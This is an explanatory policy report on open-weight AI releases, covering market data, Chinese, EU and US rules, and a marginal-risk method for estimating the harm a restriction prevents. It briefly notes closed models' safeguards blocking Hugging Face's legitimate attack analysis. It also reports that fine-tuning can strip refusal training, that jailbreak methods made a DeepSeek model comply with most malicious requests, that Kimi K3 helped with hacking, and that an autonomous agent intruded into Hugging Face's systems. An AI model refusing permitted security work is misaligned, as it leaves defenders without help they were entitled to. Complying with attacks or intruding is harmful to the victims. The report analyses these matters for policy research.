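# Whether rules on open-weight AI releases reduce harm: the missing evidence and how it could be gathered

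## What an open-weight release is and what the question asks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer makes an open-weight release by publishing a model's weights for download. People can use a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, only through a service its developer controls, usually an app or a programming interface. Governments have begun to write rules that affect open-weight releases, partly out of concern that people will use the models for fraud or cyberattacks. Whether such rules reduce harm is an empirical question that no one has yet answered well.

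"Open" usually means less for AI models than for ordinary software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a scale from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are all free for any use. Most releases that people call open source fall between these, with public weights but private training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some developers share more, such as Ai2 (2026), an American research institute that publishes its training data and intermediate snapshots of its models so that other researchers can reproduce the work. Licences also differ. According to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*,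 Amazon lets companies build commercial products on Ergo, the open-weight model it released in December 2026, provided they follow its acceptable-use policy. For questions of harm, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run and change the model even if the licence forbids it.

### What a person can do with the weights

Downloaded weights are large files, and using them requires a machine with enough memory to hold them. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the most compressed version of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and the full-precision version needs sixteen. Few individuals own such hardware, though many could rent it for an afternoon. Smaller models need far less. Willison's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes trying a 125-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a single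 desktop machine. That model would fill 250 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but Willison used a 72.5-gigabyte version that someone else had made through quantisation, which stores each number less precisely.

Anyone with a copy of the model can also change what it does. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and it takes little data and computing power compared with the original training. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points to methods that reduce these requirements further, with some loss of performance. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, which Bengio and colleagues count among the main risks of open weights.

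A modified version is a derivative model, and its maker can publish it too. Willison's compressed copy was a derivative from Unsloth, a community account that specialises in such builds. Derivatives, like originals, usually reach the public through a host. A host can be a site that distributes weights for download, of which Hugging Face is the largest, or a cloud service that runs an open-weight model for paying customers.

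Users can reach a closed model only through its provider, which can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who is asking and cut users off, as Solaiman and colleagues note. Some providers offer fine-tuning, but on their own servers and terms. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces none of these controls. The version changes only if they change it, and no one else sees the prompts or answers. Cloud hosts of open-weight models can also monitor and block their customers, but a blocked customer can run the same weights elsewhere.

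According to Dawn, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both offline for everyone because it could not easily screen its users. Anthropic could do this because it held the only working copies. A developer cannot take an open-weight model offline for everyone once other people have downloaded it.

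### The field at the end of 2026

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was about three months behind the closed frontier by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model. The rivals that Amazon (2026) chose for comparison are fairly representative of the rest: GLM 5.3 from China's Zhipu, Mistral Large 4 from France, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Releasing open weights is closer to a norm for Chinese companies than for American ones, which do it when it suits them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products, so that wide adoption helps them improve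 their models.

People download most copies from one site, Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives the American share as 36.5%. About half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters; Ergo is about 2,700 times larger.

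Unaffiliated developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models and publish the results, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Download counts are also inexact, since automated software repeatedly fetches the same small models, and neither kind of count measures the number of users.

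People who want to use an open-weight model but lack the hardware can go through a cloud host, such as Amazon, Microsoft, or specialists like Together AI and Fireworks. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. According to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, models from Chinese labs handled 73% of the text on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, and models from American labs handled 19%. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they are a poor sample of everyone else. The same article cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

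### What open release is good for

The most obvious attraction of open-weight models is price. The Manhattan Institute paper argues that any company with servers can offer them, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of the computing. The next attraction is privacy. With a recent Nvidia model described in PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, a bank can transcribe its customers' calls on a single chip of its own, so the audio never leaves the building. A third is continuity of access, which became a selling point after the June order. One founder told Dawn that he realised how much he had come to depend on Fable 5 when he lost it.

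Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities and many countries will never train one. If a developer releases a model's weights, they can study the model, test it for flaws and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues regard open weights as critical if most of the world is to take part in AI development at all. Governments also value open weights, mainly because they want to run systems on domestic hardware under domestic law.

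Open weights can also help defenders when safeguards on closed models block legitimate security work. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

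There is little evidence of how large these benefits are, and the sources describing them have an interest in the matter. Mozilla campaigns for openness, Hugging Face's business depends on it, and Amazon's account of what its customers want appears in a product announcement. Mozilla did, however, publish results that count against open models as well as for them. In its 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle. The survey shows that open models are widely used, but not what those developers would lose if a rule kept some future release off the market, which depends on how good the remaining models are. Whatever its size, that loss counts against any rule that prevents releases, and it would fall most heavily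 on people who cannot afford the alternative.

### From a rule to a harm prevented

A legislature cannot pass a law against the harm itself and expect the weights to comply. A rule on releases works, if it works, through a sequence of steps:

*rule → what developers release → which copies exist → how people modify and use them → harm*

To reduce harm, a law that requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it must reach the developer and change its decision, so that the company withholds the weights, delays them, or publishes a safer version. A Chinese company that does no business in the country may publish as before. If the decision changes, fewer dangerous copies should be made, although older models and their many derivatives remain on other people's disks. With fewer copies, fewer people should misuse such a model, and the misuses this prevents must be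 ones that would have hurt somebody.

The effect can fail at any of these steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. Suppose a law leads a company to withhold a model that fraudsters would have used to write convincing messages. If they write the same messages with another model, which researchers call substitution, the law has changed what is released and circulated, but victims lose as much money as before. Or suppose the law covers only the largest models. Because the median downloaded model is small, most Hugging Face traffic could be unaffected, yet the law could still prevent a great deal of harm if the worst misuse depends on the few models it covers. Counting releases or downloads can't show which of these is happening.

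Withholding a model's weights can prevent benefits as well as harms. A decision that keeps the model from a fraudster also keeps it from a clinic that wanted to process records in-house, though either of them might find a substitute.

### Risk assessment, monitoring and impact evaluation

People who argue about open weights often support their claims with the wrong kind of evidence. A risk assessment estimates what a model could do and how likely and severe the resulting harm would be. In 2025, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the Manhattan Institute paper, when testers used common methods of bypassing safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is a good reason to worry about how easily people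 could misuse DeepSeek's models, but the test didn't measure how many people have done so or what happened as a result.

Monitoring records what is happening in the world. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) assembled the weekly download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, covering some 2.2 billion downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also draws on Hugging Face's records of downloads and derivatives. Records of harm are much poorer than these records of copies. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that people use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, but little systematic data on how often this happens or how severe the harm is.

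An impact evaluation estimates what a rule changed. Suppose H₁ is the harm that occurs with the rule in force, and H₀ is the harm that would have occurred in the same place and period without it. The rule's effect is H₁ − H₀, which is negative if the rule reduced harm. Nobody can observe H₀, the counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for instance from a comparable place without such a rule.

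The June order shows why monitoring can't replace an estimate of a rule's effect, even when the data are good. According to Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in OpenRouter's traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. These two figures don't show how much of the fall the order caused. The order came in early June, when most of that period had passed. Closed models had also been getting more expensive to use, and GLM-5.2, which is free to download and nearly as good on several tests, came out at about the same time. Measuring the order's effect would require an estimate of what the June share would have been without it.

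Only an impact evaluation can directly answer whether rules on open-weight releases reduce harm, because the question is about H₁ − H₀. Risk assessments help identify which harms a rule might prevent, and monitoring provides the counts an evaluator would compare. No published study appears to have made that comparison for a binding rule on open-weight releases and found that harm fell.

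## Which rules exist and what they bind

Until August 2025, almost no government had bound the release of weights, which could help explain the missing evidence. Rules are now in force, but they mostly require developers to document, test or register their models, and seldom to ask permission.

Four questions help show which rules could yield evidence. Is the rule binding, backed by a penalty or a power to prohibit? Does it cover publishing weights, as opposed to chips or online services? Has any developer had to comply with it yet? Has anyone measured its effect on harm?

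### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a Chinese rule could change the world's supply more than any other. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also requires exporters of those same technologies to register before exporting, a requirement that took effect immediately.

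The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, it has become a list of things other countries can't easily get elsewhere, such as rare-earth processing. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for seventeen, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note from the Beijing law firm JT&N.

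For open weights, the most important entry is one that requires a licence to export the core technology of a large model. This includes the weights, intermediate snapshots from training, source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

*C ≥ 10²⁶, or N ≥ 2 × 10¹², or R ≤ 10*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, *N* is the number of parameters, and *R* is the model's world rank in certain capabilities at the time of export.

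The three conditions would cover very different numbers of models. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reported that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. The most any had used was about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese companies are short of chips, and many build models that store many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for any given piece of text. Training such a model takes less computing than its size suggests, so a parameter threshold covers models that an operations threshold misses. However, developers could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping their models just under 2 trillion.

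The ranking condition is the vaguest and may be the broadest. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, but the draft does not name any ranking body. The condition counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and volume of use, so a cheap model of middling ability might need a licence because many people use it.

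Other entries depend on a model's training data or its uses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of models that companies train on what China classes as "core data" and offer as services. It would also ban the export of certain AI tools that generate malicious code and hide it from detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that find software vulnerabilities and meet specified benchmarks would need a licence, as would models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. JT&N notes an exception for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

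Two provisions make it unlikely that the licence requirement will end the open release of China's best models. First, the controls don't cover technology that has already entered the public domain, whether through open-source release or an academic paper, so nobody would need a licence for weights that are already on Hugging Face. Second, the ministry has promised automatic licences for new open-source releases of restricted technology. Its spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that exporters could essentially file and go ahead. The promise doesn't extend to the technologies on the prohibited list.

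It is still unclear how an automatic licence would work for a public download, because the ordinary procedure involves a foreign customer and a signed contract, and a company that publishes weights has neither. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) sets out that procedure. An exporter must obtain a letter of intent before it negotiates seriously with a foreign customer, and officials have 30 working days to decide whether to issue one. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for the permit, and the ministry has another 15 working days to decide.

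The catalogue may also do little for victims of AI misuse, even in its final form. According to CCTV News, the ministry says a company can offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app or programming interface without an export licence, but installing the same model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A fraudster abroad could therefore rent access to a model that a foreign hospital could not install without a licence. This distinction makes more sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in China, and ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protection of intellectual property. The entries on malicious code are more clearly connected to harm, since the ministry justifies them by the danger that hostile groups could obtain such tools.

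The catalogue appears to have still been a draft in early December. In a note dated 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls it a consultation draft, but the firm also advises companies to consider commenting, which suggests it wrote the note before the consultation closed on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin also treated the new entries as proposals.

### The registration duty

The duty to register doesn't depend on the final catalogue. Since 16 October, a Chinese exporter of any listed technology has had to register before it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by that date, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they give the recipient, destination, intended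 use and expected value on the registration form. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

Announcement 48 does not list open-source release among the cases that require registration. JT&N gives a licence to use model weights as an example of an export that must be registered, and nearly every open-weight release comes with a licence. The form also has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But Akin considered the scope of the duty to register unsettled more than a month after it began.

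At least two developers have acted as if it covers open releases. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that neither company immediately answered the agency's questions. MiniMax confirmed the next day that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The post is the only evidence for DeepSeek, and it identified no model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations, as Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out.

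Several news outlets reported in headlines that the companies had won "approval", which makes the process sound more like licensing than it is. The announcement lists no grounds for refusing a registration. It also lists no penalty for failing to register, so any penalty would have to come from the trade law it is based on. The reports show that a government now receives notice of at least some open-weight releases before or soon after they happen, but not that registration has stopped, delayed or altered a release.

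### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the most demanding rules on open weights now in force. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and applies to any company that places one on the European market, wherever the company is based. The act's preamble counts direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, so a Chinese or American developer can't avoid the law by publishing weights instead of selling access.

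Article 53 requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model and they publish the weights together with information on its architecture and use. Developers who meet these conditions and are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A model whose licence forbids commercial use may not qualify for these exemptions, even if its weights are public.

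The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and the Commission can designate other models. The documentation duties and the requirement for a representative then apply. Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. Some of these duties fit open weights poorly. For example, a developer can protect the weights from theft only until it releases them, because anyone can then download them.

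The European compute threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. ChinaTalk cites estimates that put the largest Chinese models above the European threshold and well below the Chinese one. The EU could therefore require the developer of a leading Chinese open-weight model to test it for systemic risks even when the model falls below every other jurisdiction's compute threshold. Most downloaded models are much smaller and face the lighter requirements. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that amount, so the makers of most derivatives have no duties as model developers under the act.

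These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would stop the developer's own distribution but not other people's copies. The act is binding and in force, but nobody can yet judge its enforcement because it is not established whether the Commission has used any of these powers against an open-weight developer.

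### The United States

The US government came closest to licensing model weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the official reason, which was that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The essay also finds that an exemption for fine-tuned models would have covered nearly all derivatives.

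Under the exemption, a company could have published its weights without permission, though it would have needed permission to send them to a single foreign customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply. The rule would have provided little evidence about the effect of controlling open models, although people sometimes cite it as a failed attempt to control them.

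With no federal law in place, states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of deployment includes giving outsiders a model to modify or copy, with no exception for open weights. A developer that has published the required documents can release the model, since SB 53 gives the state no power to stop it.

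New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach as California's SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law is likely to affect many open-weight releases soon. The Chinese models in ChinaTalk's comparison fall far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Amazon easily meets SB 53's revenue test, so the law's full requirements would apply to Ergo if its training crossed that threshold. They would not apply to the small models that make up most downloads.

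Several federal proposals would go further. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which would require only the largest developers to test their models and submit to regular outside review. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

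The judge could act on a closed model before or after release, but an order on an open-weight model would be fully effective only if it came before the upload, when officials might have little evidence beyond the developer's own tests. Other proposals would restrict open release even more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions support for mandatory kill switches. Developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a strict version of that requirement would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

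None of these proposals was law by the beginning of December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring considers it uncertain what any legislation would cover and when it would come. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster. They also describe a push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill, but those controls concern chips. The executive branch can act quickly against particular models, as it did against Anthropic's in June, though those were closed. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese open-weight models to a general ban.

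### Why governments have held back

Competition between the United States and China is one reason neither has done much to stop its own companies from publishing weights. American businesses already depend heavily on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by two congressional committees, which found that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all told the committees that Chinese models were competitive on price, performance and flexibility.

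A rule that made American companies withhold models would probably push more of these customers towards Chinese ones. The committees recommend that the United States build up its own open-weight industry, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute goes further and proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight developers. The likely shift to Chinese models is a serious argument against a rule that binds only domestic companies, but a much weaker one against rules like the EU's, which apply to every developer in the market, provided regulators can enforce them abroad.

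Some of the companies trying to influence these rules have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Both do business with such models, as do most of the letter's other corporate backers. Yet The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

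Beijing has had reasons to allow open releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these releases have spread Chinese technology around the world, attracted investment and talent to start-ups, and put pressure on expensive American rivals. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Since the government could have stopped the releases, Webster infers that it considered the risks of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely, but thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might. Announcement 48, which came two months later, fits his account fairly well, since it combines cyber restrictions with easy licences for open source.

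In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech is also an obstacle. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they publish. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to release them looks like a prior restraint. The closest precedents concern ordinary computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the rehearing never produced a final ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

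Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Paradis, writing in Lawfare in July 2024, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to be treated as pure speech. If they were treated that way, the government would have to justify a restriction under strict scrutiny, by showing that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Paradis conceded that the point was contestable and did not conclude that AI was beyond regulation.

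Later work has tended to take intermediate positions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a model's outputs communicate anything from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must review any ban promptly. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the decision to a judge, would be easier to defend on this ground than one that let an agency refuse a licence by itself.

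The First Amendment makes licensing legally risky in the United States but does not rule it out. Lighter rules may not avoid the problem, since a law that requires companies to publish information compels them to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure requirements may face challenges too, with California as an early test. The First Amendment does not explain why regulators in the EU and China have been cautious.

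### How far the premise holds

The table is current as of early December 2026. "None known" means no published study appears to have estimated the rule's effect on harm.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers the release of weights? | Applied? | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration duty | Yes, though the announcement names no penalty | Apparently, judging by the reported registrations | Since 16 October 2026 | None known |
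| China: draft export catalogue | Not yet | Yes, for restricted models not already public, with automatic licences promised | No | Nothing to measure |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | Yes, with lighter duties below the systemic-risk threshold | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | None known |
| US: January 2025 export rule | Would have been | No, it exempted published weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Nothing to measure |
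| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Since January 2026 | None known |
| New York: RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, for the largest models | Not yet | Nothing to measure |
| US: federal bills | No | Some would | No | Nothing to measure |

Governments have now implemented binding rules on open-weight releases. The European duties alone show this, and California's law and China's registration duty are further evidence. Nobody appears to have measured yet how such a rule affects harm.

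No government is known to have used a general rule to stop a developer from publishing weights, so an evaluator who began work today could at most estimate the effects of requiring developers to test, document or register their models. Even that would be difficult, because the Commission's enforcement powers are four months old and the Chinese duty is seven weeks old. Studying either one would not show how much harm a government could prevent by keeping a dangerous model off the internet.

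## How much harm a restriction on one release can prevent

A government that kept a dangerous model off the internet would prevent only the harm that people could not have done without that model. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

### The steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a six-step method from computer security to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The next two steps are to establish how much risk exists without open models and what defences people already have, such as spam filters. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could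 defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found gaps in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the studies were wrong. For example, one study found that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was available on the internet.

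They also assessed two misuses themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for it maliciously, and defenders could run the same searches. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which already had known victims. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people with no special skill could use it.

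The low rating for vulnerability searches is nearly three years old and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks weaker now. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

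*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with a baseline of existing tools and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an exception. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory problems in biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Those scores suggest a small marginal risk, yet OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. A baseline helps in judging the added risk, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

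### A formula for one restriction

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many incidents a restriction on one release would prevent:

*harm prevented = m × u × k × (1 − r) × D*

Here *m* is the number of relevant incidents a month, *u* is the share that would involve this model if its developer released it, and *k* is the chance that the rule keeps the weights from misusers. Of the people who would have used the model, a share *r* would succeed with another tool (substitution). *D* is the number of months until someone releases an equivalent model.

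Suppose *m* = 100, *u* = 0.2, *k* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 and *D* = 4. These numbers are invented, as are all the others used with the formula below. Over four months there would be 400 incidents, 80 of them involving the model. The rule would be expected to keep the weights from the people behind 72 of those 80, but half of the 72 incidents would still happen by other means. The restriction would therefore prevent 36 of the 400 incidents, or 9%. An evaluator might need a long time to detect a fall that small.

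The table keeps *m*, *u* and *k* the same and varies the other two.

| Share who succeed with another tool (*r*) | Prevented if *D* = 1 month | Prevented if *D* = 4 months | Prevented if *D* = 12 months | Share of incidents during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 36 | 108 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 64.8 | 194.4 | 16.2% |

The rule prevents about one incident at one extreme and nearly 200 at the other. A longer delay raises the number prevented but not the percentage, because more incidents would also have happened in the longer period. Even with no substitution, the percentage could not exceed *u* × *k*, which is 18% here. A rule can prevent a much larger share only if it covers a model that most of the misusers would choose. If *u* were 0.8, *r* 0.1 and *D* 12 months, the restriction would prevent about 778 of 1,200 incidents, or 65%. An attack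 that only one available model could carry out might come close to this case.

The formula assumes that people start misusing a model at full scale on the day of its release. In practice they need time to adopt it, so the formula probably overstates the value of a short delay. It also counts every incident equally, so for a rare catastrophe, where *m* might be one in a thousand, an analyst would have to multiply the result by the expected number of deaths or the cost of the damage. The value of *k* is less than 1 because weights can leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's attempt in 2023 to limit who could have the weights of its LLaMA 1 model as evidence of how hard such limits are to enforce.

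### What misusers would use instead

The share who would succeed anyway, *r*, depends mostly on the next-best tool. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release at the end of July. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the leading open-weight model, but far behind the best American closed models. It did not refuse requests to help with attacks.

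If a rule had stopped the release of K3's weights, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2. The rule would have prevented only attacks that needed K3's additional ability and that the attacker couldn't carry out with a closed model or by hand. That makes *r* high for simple attacks and lower for difficult ones. It also varies with the attacker, because an intelligence agency has many alternatives to any given model and a novice may have none. Zhang argues that evaluators should specify whom they are worried about, including the person's skills, money and time.

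How much harm a restriction can prevent depends on what the alternative models cost to use, as well as what they can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but someone who wanted to attack thousands of weakly protected targets could find $85 an attempt too expensive, which would make a closed model a poor substitute even if its safeguards failed.

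Substitution also explains why the high marginal risk of open image models is weak support for restricting the next one. Kapoor and colleagues called that risk considerable, but they were comparing open models as a group with older tools. Many of those models run on a laptop or phone, and the researchers expected people to keep misusing them whatever safeguards later models had. An older model is usually good enough for someone who wants to make such images today, so *r* for a new release is probably close to 1.

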